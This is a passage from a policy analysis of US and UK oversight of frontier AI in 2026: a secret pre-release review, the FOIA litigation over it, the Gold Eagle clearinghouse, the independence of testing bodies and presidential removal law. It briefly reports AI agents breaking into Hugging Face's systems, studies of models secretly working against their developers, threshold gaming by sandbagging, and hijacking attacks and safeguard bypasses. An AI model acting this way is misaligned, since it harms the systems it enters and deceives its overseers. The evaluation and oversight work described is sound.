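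Section 3 ends by barring anyone from reading it as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Companies may still need a licence under other laws, because Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. Lutnick relied on one of those powers when he required licences for Anthropic's models. Under Section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company that officials reject as a trusted partner cannot use the order to challenge them in court.

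The government had considered a 90-day review before settling on 30 days, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. It is unclear when officials shortened it. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the final text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May, so the change either came before then or was one of the few made afterwards. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had already invited leading AI executives to a signing when it abruptly postponed the order in late May.

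New models arrive every few weeks or months, so a 90-day period could have erased most of a developer's lead over a rival. The shorter period gives testers less time to find weaknesses that may be hard to detect. Testers with more time might still miss some, since outsiders often try things that official testers do not. Amazon's researchers reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards two days after its launch, although Anthropic had reportedly tested the model with the government beforehand.

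### How voluntary is the review?

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was an early test. The company limited it to trusted partners in June at the government's request. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing to obtain the review's rules. Its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement to restrict the models to partners the government had vetted. The nonprofit makes this claim "on information and belief", which means that it believes the claim but cannot yet prove it.

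CNBC reported in July that officials were deciding who got access, but the White House has denied that it approves releases. The best evidence on both claims came out in October, when the government had to describe the records it was withholding from Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a news site about AI, summarises the government's index. The index lists 28 messages to AI companies, all emails except one letter from the Commerce Department, which identified trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model".

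So officials were at least approving who received the model. The White House's denial may still be literally true, because approving a list of customers is different from approving a launch. That difference matters to a developer, which can later release the model generally without asking, but much less to a bank or software company that wants the model now and is not on the list.

The earliest message is dated 25 June and the finished framework 31 July, so the government was clearing partners for about five weeks before it had completed the rules for doing so. Officials may have settled the threshold for a covered model early, or applied the term to these models only later, when they compiled the index.

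The order imposes no penalty on companies that decline to take part. But Ropes & Gray expects that if most large developers join, those that stay out may face informal pressure and damage to their reputation. Mondaq also cites the risk of national security scrutiny and suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice.

Developers also have their own reasons to cooperate. Government testers may find a dangerous flaw that the company missed, and a company that took part has a better defence if something goes wrong later. Their participation is therefore weak evidence that the government forced them. If a large developer refused and suffered no consequences, that would be much better evidence that the government had not. The order is voluntary, but that word poorly describes the position of a company like Anthropic, which knows that the same administration can take its models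 offline on a Friday afternoon.

### Gold Eagle

Early access helps defenders only if somebody repairs the flaws the models find. Several companies might scan the same software and report the same flaw while nobody scans another program. The order therefore directed the Treasury secretary to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates who scans what, checks that reported flaws are real, decides which repairs are most urgent and helps distribute them.

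The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. In the press release, which Protect Democracy quotes, it said Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and prioritise flaws from across industries. It did not name any participating company, describe the terms of participation or cite a law authorising the programme.

Companies may be reluctant to share security flaws if doing so exposes them to lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from liability when they share certain information about cyber threats, but only while Congress keeps renewing it. The protections lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress later extended them to 30 September 2026. At Gold Eagle's launch, a senior official said that without another renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". The Senate voted in August to extend the protections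 until 11 December, while the House passed a budget bill without an extension. The two chambers had not resolved this difference when Protect Democracy sued on 1 September.

This gave Congress more influence over Gold Eagle than over the review of models, since the administration needed its vote. Legislators could have demanded to see the programme's terms in return. Protect Democracy argues in its complaint that they were instead about to decide on the protections without knowing how the programme worked. The 2015 act does not remove every risk for participants. Ropes & Gray advises companies to check that the act covers what they share, because somebody might later demand the data in a lawsuit.

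### What outsiders could learn

The 60 days allowed for the framework ended on 1 August. Two days later, an official told reporters that it was complete but would not say what it contained. The White House also declined to say who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this did not mean the government would "broadcast" it "to everyone", so secrecy laws did not seem to be the obstacle at that point.

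On 4 August officials previewed the framework for executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reports that models with published weights were exempt, though officials were considering including them later. Two people familiar with the meeting said that some in the industry felt they had received little guidance. Others replied that the framework would change as the technology developed. Theresa Payton, a chief information officer in the Bush administration, told Mitchell that nobody had a good understanding of what would get a model into trouble. Attending the preview may therefore have been less of an advantage than it seemed to outsiders.

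Members of Congress, like the public, had to ask for information. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter about reports that officials had ordered the testing centre CAISI to stop publishing its findings. On 3 August five senators sent a letter asking for an unclassified answer and calling for a statute. Representative Lori Trahan told Mitchell she was disappointed that the White House had blocked the framework's release. Letters and statements put some pressure on an administration but don't oblige it to answer. A committee can issue a subpoena, though this usually requires the support of the majority party.

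Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if an agency refuses to release them. Sam Hammond, AI policy director at the Foundation for American Innovation, requested the framework and called final agency decisions like this "textbook public records". Protect Democracy then filed its own *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) on 7 August. On 1 September it sued the White House science office, the Treasury, the export-control bureau BIS and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the White House.

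Protect Democracy requested the text of the framework, the identities of the participants, the terms on which they took part, the criteria for access and the legal authority for the framework. It did not request the classified benchmark or the threshold. The group asked for an urgent court order because a new model might go through the review every few weeks, and several decisions would already have been made under the hidden rules by the time an ordinary lawsuit ended. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports that the group sought disclosure by 30 September.

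The request had unusually broad support. On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations, 28 in all, sent President Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework (ARI, 2026). The signatories included the free-market group Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They accepted that parts of the framework might need to stay secret, but not its standards, requirements or structure.

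The government first responded in mid-September with 132 pages of records. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who had received copies from Protect Democracy, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) that the framework had been only "very partly" revealed. Around the same time, the two sides agreed on a narrower request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce the key documents despite this agreement.

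### The refusal of 30 October

The National Cyber Director's office refused the request in a letter on behalf of all four agencies. The office had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them, even in part. The law requires agencies to release any portion they can reasonably separate from the secret material, and the office said there was no such portion. An accompanying index briefly described each record and listed the legal exemptions the government claimed for it. The table follows Bot Mutiny's summary.

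| What Protect Democracy asked for | What the government found | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | A seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| The trusted partners | 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages, dated 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |
| The legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle | A seven-page draft executive order, dated 24 May | 5 |
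| Terms of participation in Gold Eagle | No record described in this way | None |

The government relied on four exemptions in all, with no more than three for any one record.

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified for national security. The letter says disclosure could cause "grave damage", which is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified. The government may have an explanation, since US rules let officials classify an unpublished document after someone requests it, under stricter conditions. A judge could ask when and why they classified the framework.

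**Exemption 3** applies when another law requires secrecy. The government cites the 2015 cybersecurity act, which shields threat information that companies share with the government from public records requests. The argument is easier to follow for the partner lists, which came from the companies, than for rules that officials wrote themselves.

**Exemption 4** covers confidential commercial information. According to the government, the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. If officials choose from a developer's existing customers, a hospital or small software company that does not already buy from that developer may never be considered, however useful its access would be. The use of these lists also lends some support to the White House's claim that companies keep control of their releases, because the companies draw up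 the lists.

**Exemption 5** protects internal discussions, legal advice and communications with the president. It fits the draft order well, since the index mentions a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It fits the finished framework less clearly, because the protection for internal discussions normally applies to drafts and advice, not policies the government has adopted. The protection for presidential communications can extend to finished documents, so the government's claim may depend on how closely the framework was tied to advice for the president.

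The draft order is also the only record the government offered on legal authority. If a fuller legal opinion exists, the search missed it or the narrowed request did not cover it. The lack of a new statute does not make the review illegal, because an executive order can direct agencies to cooperate with willing companies without one. But a rejected company has no statute to cite if it thinks officials went too far.

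By 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions, so the records were still secret, but a judge can examine them privately and order the government to release them. Courts have more power here than they had over the export-control order, because Congress did not exempt the model review from the Freedom of Information Act. The process is still slow, however. Twelve weeks passed between Protect Democracy's request and the refusal, and in that time OpenAI began releasing Astra. The partner messages in the index run until 17 September, more than two weeks after the suit began.

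### Is the secrecy justified?

According to Mitchell, defenders of the secrecy gave two reasons for it: national security and the fact that the framework was still changing.

National security is a strong reason to hide the benchmark. If the test questions became public, they could end up in training data, and a high score would no longer show real ability. A developer that knew the exact threshold might also train a model to score just below it to avoid review. Attackers can also learn from realistic hacking tests, for example when a test describes an unrepaired flaw.

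These dangers hardly apply to the rest of the framework. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing how long a review lasts, which official decides or whether a company can object. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted in Mitchell's report that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

The worry about gaming the test also applies mainly to the largest developers, because they build the models that might cross the threshold. Yet these developers got a preview of the rules, and the order allows officials to share assessments with them. Congress and consumer groups have no models of their own, so they could not cheat on the test. Officials could reply that developers have good reason to keep quiet about rules that affect their own unreleased products, while a document sent to Congress would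 soon leak. That would be an argument for showing the sensitive parts to a few elected members, as Congress and the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear secrets. Protect Democracy alleged in September that Congress had not seen the rules at all, which the risk of leaks would not explain.

Publishing the names of trusted partners is harder to justify, because criminals would learn whose accounts to attack to reach a powerful model, and a developer's rivals would learn who its customers are. The government could publish the selection criteria and the number of partners in each industry without either risk. Outsiders could then see, for instance, whether large banks had received access and rural hospitals had not.

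Agencies often publish rules and revise them later, so the fact that the framework is still changing is a weak reason to keep it secret. Secrecy also makes it easier to change the rules for one company without anyone else noticing. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of playing companies off against one another and retaliating against AI companies that limited the use of their technology. Published rules would help officials who are acting fairly rebut such accusations, much as the FDA's published vaccine criteria helped its scientists in 2020.

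The secrecy may disadvantage smaller developers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. ARI warns in its letter that this could entrench the largest laboratories and let them shape the rules in their own favour. A small company hoping to build a frontier model cannot plan for a review whose rules it has not seen, and its investors cannot estimate the delay.

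The exemption for open-weight models reduces this disadvantage for now, since their developers have no review to prepare for. But it also leaves out the releases that nobody can reverse, for which a check beforehand is most valuable. The exemption may have a practical justification, because the strongest American models are mostly closed and the government has even less influence over weights published abroad. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials considered this trade-off.

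### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, five days after the companies signed the White House Accord. Its chair, Jay Clayton, had been director of national intelligence for two months. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* describes the three officials who lead the force with him:

- Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition.
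- Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive.
- Scott Kupor runs the federal government's personnel office and was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm.

*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as a member, and Hindustan Times lists Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth. David Sacks, who defended the June export order, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

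The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its 120-day deadline falls around 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. According to Hindustan Times, its report will cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation, among other subjects. The force is also to consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) says the force will examine how the government could use its existing powers to respond better to such incidents.

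The White House has released little detail about the group. Its reported charter covers coordination and recommendations, with no mention of a power to approve a model, block a release or overrule the NSA's director. But the members have powers through their own agencies. Ferguson's commission can take companies to court, and Hegseth's department had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist, so a developer would be unwise to treat a request from the members as only advice.

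The Justice Department has set up its own task force, which will be its main contact with Clayton's group. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that prosecutors may have to notify this task force when they seek to open an AI-related investigation, and again before they bring charges or settle. This could prevent separate offices from taking contradictory positions. It would also give a small group in Washington early notice of cases against AI companies, though the law firm says the practical effect is not yet clear.

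Congress did not create the Super Intelligence Force, and the president can ignore the force's advice or dissolve it. Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or be a public-relations exercise. Senators have some leverage over the force's chair, Clayton, because the Senate confirmed him as intelligence director and its committees can question him in that role.

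Clayton's appointment also gives the intelligence agencies more influence over decisions about commercial models. The agencies had already sought a larger role in evaluating them, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*. Clayton heads the intelligence community, which includes the NSA, whose director decides which models the review covers.

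## The independence of the bodies that test models

Officials who cannot test a model themselves depend on whoever does. The NSA's director decides which models the federal review covers by comparing their scores on a classified benchmark with a threshold. Whoever designs the tests and reports the scores may therefore determine the outcome without having any formal power over a release. Decision-makers can also ignore careful testing.

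In June 2026, the commerce secretary issued an order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline, one day after Amazon passed on findings from its researchers, who had no authority over the model. The government's own testing centre, CAISI, had apparently tested the model a few days earlier. According to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, those tests seem to have had little influence. The decision came out of a struggle between advisers, cabinet members and business leaders who had access to the president. Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

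### From CAISI to CAISSI

The centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, set it up under a directive from President Biden. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before and after release, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*.

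Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would argue abroad against burdensome regulation of American technology. Lutnick could make these changes without Congress because no statute defines the centre's responsibilities.

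CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, but they let it influence products directly. In 2025 its staff found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The staff first thought attackers could not use the flaws, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) presents this as a good example of collaboration. A company usually wants to hear about flaws like these, but it has less reason to welcome a finding that would delay a launch.

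Collin Burns, the director who served for four days in April 2026, was a former Anthropic researcher. The White House asked him to resign after realising this, according to a Washington Post report that MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him. White House officials also told CAISI to remove the May announcement of its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from its website.

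In June, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, says the halt was to last while the government implemented the executive order on reviewing unreleased models. Some officials took the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. They also complained that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The government finished its framework for the reviews on 31 July, but CAISI had not resumed publication by November.

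Fall resigned in July, after three months. The administration gave no reason, though a department official said everyone had understood from the start that his appointment was interim (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that CAISI was not among the government bodies named as participants in Gold Eagle, the new clearinghouse for security flaws.

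By October the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials described an informal version of this arrangement in the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

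### Is closeness to the White House a problem?

Critics fear that the White House will mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anybody has altered a finding, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing while the centre publishes nothing.

Supporters of the move hope it will bring more attention and money, and a White House official also cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department as a reason for it. The events of June support this argument, because CAISI's tests had little influence when its staff worked in a standards agency some distance from the people making the decision.

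Officials can advise the president privately and still publish their findings. If CAISI had published its tests of Fable 5, outsiders might have been able to check Anthropic's claim that other models could do the same things. Instead, the government and Anthropic each cited CAISI's work to support their own positions, and nobody else could read it.

A small budget also limits the centre's independence, because a small staff must rely more on what developers choose to show it. The centre gets $10 million a year from Congress and, according to Transformer, can spend another $5 million in 2026 from a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The UK institute has almost six times that $15 million total, roughly $80 million to $90 million, and more than three times as many staff.

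The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would give the American centre a statutory basis and raise its funding to $20 million. A statute would make it harder for a hostile administration to close the centre or change its purpose. It might not have kept Burns in his post, since the White House can still press a director to resign unless the law protects his job.

OpenAI has also asked the government to strengthen the centre. This supports the case for the centre's technical work, but OpenAI also has a commercial interest. A developer may prefer a skilled civilian tester that cannot delay a launch over national security officials who could slow it down.

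### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute has no more power over developers than CAISI. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, no act of Parliament establishes it, and companies give it their models voluntarily. Ministers could change its purpose much as Lutnick changed CAISI's. They answer to Parliament for its work, and a select committee of MPs can question them and the institute's officials. But a company that disliked the institute's findings could stop sending it models, and the committee would have no ready way to make the company resume.

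The institute is also close to the centre of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and the interim director who took over in September 2025 came from GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency. Similar ties worry critics in Washington, yet the institute has continued to publish research. Transformer also finds that the institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart, partly through its work with regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute's record is good evidence that a testing body can be close to political leaders and still publish its research, although a future prime minister could order it to stop.

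Developers publish some of the institute's findings. The documents that OpenAI released with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found. The British testers were not necessarily better, since developers decide what to include and CAISI may have reported its findings privately. Readers can still see that an outside body found weaknesses and ask whether the developer fixed them.

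### How private evaluators work

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, tests models for several leading developers. In *Featured Research* on its website, it says it takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, almost five times the year's funding for CAISI, the American government's centre.

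Developers sometimes show METR more than they show the public. For a review in March, Anthropic gave METR (2026) an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and METR commented on what the public version left out. In another review, of the risks from AI systems that automate research, METR tried to mark each conclusion that depends on non-public evidence, so that readers could tell which ones they must take on trust (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold that evidence.

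An investigation of OpenAI shows how much outsiders can learn when evaluators publish. In August, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research reported on the AI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*, the investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

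OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report, and its comments led the two groups to change the structure, emphasis and tone. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also disclosed that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected what they wrote and redacted. Readers can take these conditions into account when deciding how far to trust the report, even though they can't see what was removed.

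This worry gives a developer influence even when it pays nothing and has no veto. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Some contracts also formally restrict evaluators. One that Reuters saw barred the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. To judge a risk, readers may need information that a company regards as a trade secret.

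There is no agreed standard for such reviews. AVERI, an organisation led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed one with four levels of assurance, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Developers are not required to adopt it.

### The pledges of September 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that developers should slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei wants companies to "make wise use of the time we gain". The essay calls for coordination between developers and between governments, but Anthropic could let outside evaluators work inside the company without that coordination.

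Under the terms summarised in Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. They could speak directly to employees and publish without editorial control, although Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Amodei conceded a weakness in Anthropic's existing reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

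Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its supervisor, and the supervisor can order changes. His June proposal was closer to banking supervision. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would have let the government block releases and made outside testing compulsory. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares to the public.

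Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that Sam Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. But as of 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' sources. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

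### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done since

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against other significant commercial ties of this kind. A firm that hopes for more business from a developer has a reason to avoid embarrassing it.

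METR's arrangement came closer to Amodei's promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

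- Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, works on these terms.
- Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact their reports, but they can challenge the redactions publicly.
- Evaluators have employee-like access, with similar rights to publish. METR works on these terms.

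OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table is based on thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter article that quotes the published terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run; a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
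| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms fall well short of employee-level access. Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If another employee approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may report a refusal to confirm. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the US broadcaster NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees,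 and that it expects these relationships to deepen.

Apollo has some protection. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data simply because it was unfavourable. But OpenAI can restrict the evidence Apollo publishes for its conclusions, which may prevent other researchers from checking them.

The four agreements also give outsiders little information about how OpenAI decides on a release. None of the assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second study of about eight weeks for early 2027. It would include information on how test results affect release decisions. Until then, outsiders may learn that OpenAI's tests are good, but not whether executives act on the results.

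### Three kinds of tester compared

CAISI, the UK institute and private evaluators all depend on developers' cooperation, and none can stop a release. Publication is therefore their main way to warn anyone beyond the developer and the officials who already know.

| | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | Private evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Appointment** | The Commerce Department, with the White House able to force a director out | Ministers and senior officials | Each organisation hires its own staff, but the developer chooses the organisation |
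| **Money** | $10 million a year from Congress, plus a loan | Roughly $80–90 million a year from the government | Outside funding for METR; Anthropic pays Faculty |
| **Access** | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Agreements that the developer can limit |
| **Publication** | Stopped in June 2026 | Publishes research; developers also report some findings | Varies; METR needs no approval from Anthropic, but SecureBio does |
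| **Power to stop a release** | None | None | None |

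## How much insulation laws and courts allow

A legislature could give one of the bodies that test models the power to stop a release, but it may not be able to protect that body from the head of government. In the United States, Congress can now seldom shield an agency from the president, while the president can often act on AI without Congress. A small group in Washington that decides on releases is therefore likely to be well insulated from legislators but hardly at all from the White House.

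### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

A president who can dismiss an official at any time is likely to get the decision he wants. For more than a century, Congress has therefore let presidents remove the members of certain commissions only "for cause", which usually means inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Constitution has no clause on removing officials other than by impeachment, so the Supreme Court has had to decide whether this protection is valid.

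In *Myers v. United States* (1926) the Court sided with President Wilson, who had fired a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that a statute required. Nine years later it ruled against President Roosevelt in *Humphrey's Executor*. Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without giving a cause. The justices held that the FTC's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and involved no executive power, so Congress could protect its members from being fired without cause. Independent commissions relied on that reasoning for ninety years, though later justices narrowed it.

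In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, the day before Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic's models, the Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that officials who use this power must answer to him under threat of dismissal. Voters can then hold the president responsible for what those officials do.

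Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's view that dividing the executive reduces its "activity, secrecy, and dispatch". Defenders of small AI bodies make a similar case for speed and secrecy, but Roberts used it to support control by the president rather than independence from him. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the ruling gives the president "far greater power than ever before", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court* (2026). She also pointed to 140 years of political practice in favour of independent agencies.

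The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve the same day. Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The justices voted five to four to let her stay while she challenges the dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that a president must give a governor notice and a chance to respond before removing her. The Court did not decide whether Trump had good cause.

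The majority based the exception on history, treating the Federal Reserve as the successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had created and kept away from presidential control. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, found the two rulings in "serious tension". The exception gives little help to people who want to model an AI regulator on a central bank, because an AI regulator has no predecessor from the 1790s.

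### What an independent AI commission could still be

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists three activities that the justices counted as executive power: issuing binding rules for private parties, judging cases inside the agency, and suing in federal court on behalf of the United States. The justices did not fully define the term, but a commission that licensed frontier models or ordered a recall would almost certainly do at least one of these things. Congress could still create such a commission, but the president could probably dismiss its members at will.

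That makes delegation much less useful as a form of commitment. A developer with friends in the White House could expect the president to replace a strict AI commissioner, much as the public would expect a government to replace a strict central banker who had no job security.

A body that only tests models and publishes the results has a better chance of being insulated. The Court acknowledged that some federal offices carry no executive power, so Congress might be able to protect the director of a purely advisory testing centre. The Court also left open how far its ruling applies to "inferior officers", who work under a department head. The director of CAISSI, whom the commerce secretary appoints, might be one.

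The Congressional Research Service describes several other ways to limit a president's control over a commission. Congress can require the Senate's consent to appointments, a minimum number of members for any decision, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party. These rules slow an agency and can paralyse it. For AI, a deadlock would keep a model off the market if developers needed the commission's approval, but would allow its release if the commission had to vote to stop a launch. In the latter case, a president who wanted fewer restrictions could dismiss the minority members and leave the commission unable to act.

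Even if Congress could not protect officials from removal, it could protect their decisions by writing a precise statute. Officials who had to apply a threshold set by Congress would have less room to please a president, and a court could check their work. A vague statute may also become harder to defend in court. Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* (2026) describes Justice Neil Gorsuch's suggestion that the end of removal protection could prompt courts to reconsider how much power Congress may give agencies. The nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court last struck down statutes on that ground in 1935, but a general instruction to keep frontier AI safe would tempt it to do so again.

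States have more freedom, because *Slaughter* concerns the federal presidency. Under California's constitution, only the legislature, not the governor, can remove members of the state's utilities commission. Removal requires a two-thirds vote of each house and must be for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption. The state could set up an AI commission on similar terms if federal law left it some authority over AI releases.

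### How far the president can act alone

A federal official needs legal authority, normally from a statute, to force a company to do something. Older statutes are often broadly worded, but two recent lines of cases have made it harder to stretch that wording.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. An order that withdraws a general-purpose model from hundreds of millions of people looks like a decision of that significance. But judges have traditionally deferred more to presidents on national security and foreign affairs. When the Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, only three of the six justices in the majority relied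 on the doctrine. The other three relied on an ordinary reading of the statute.

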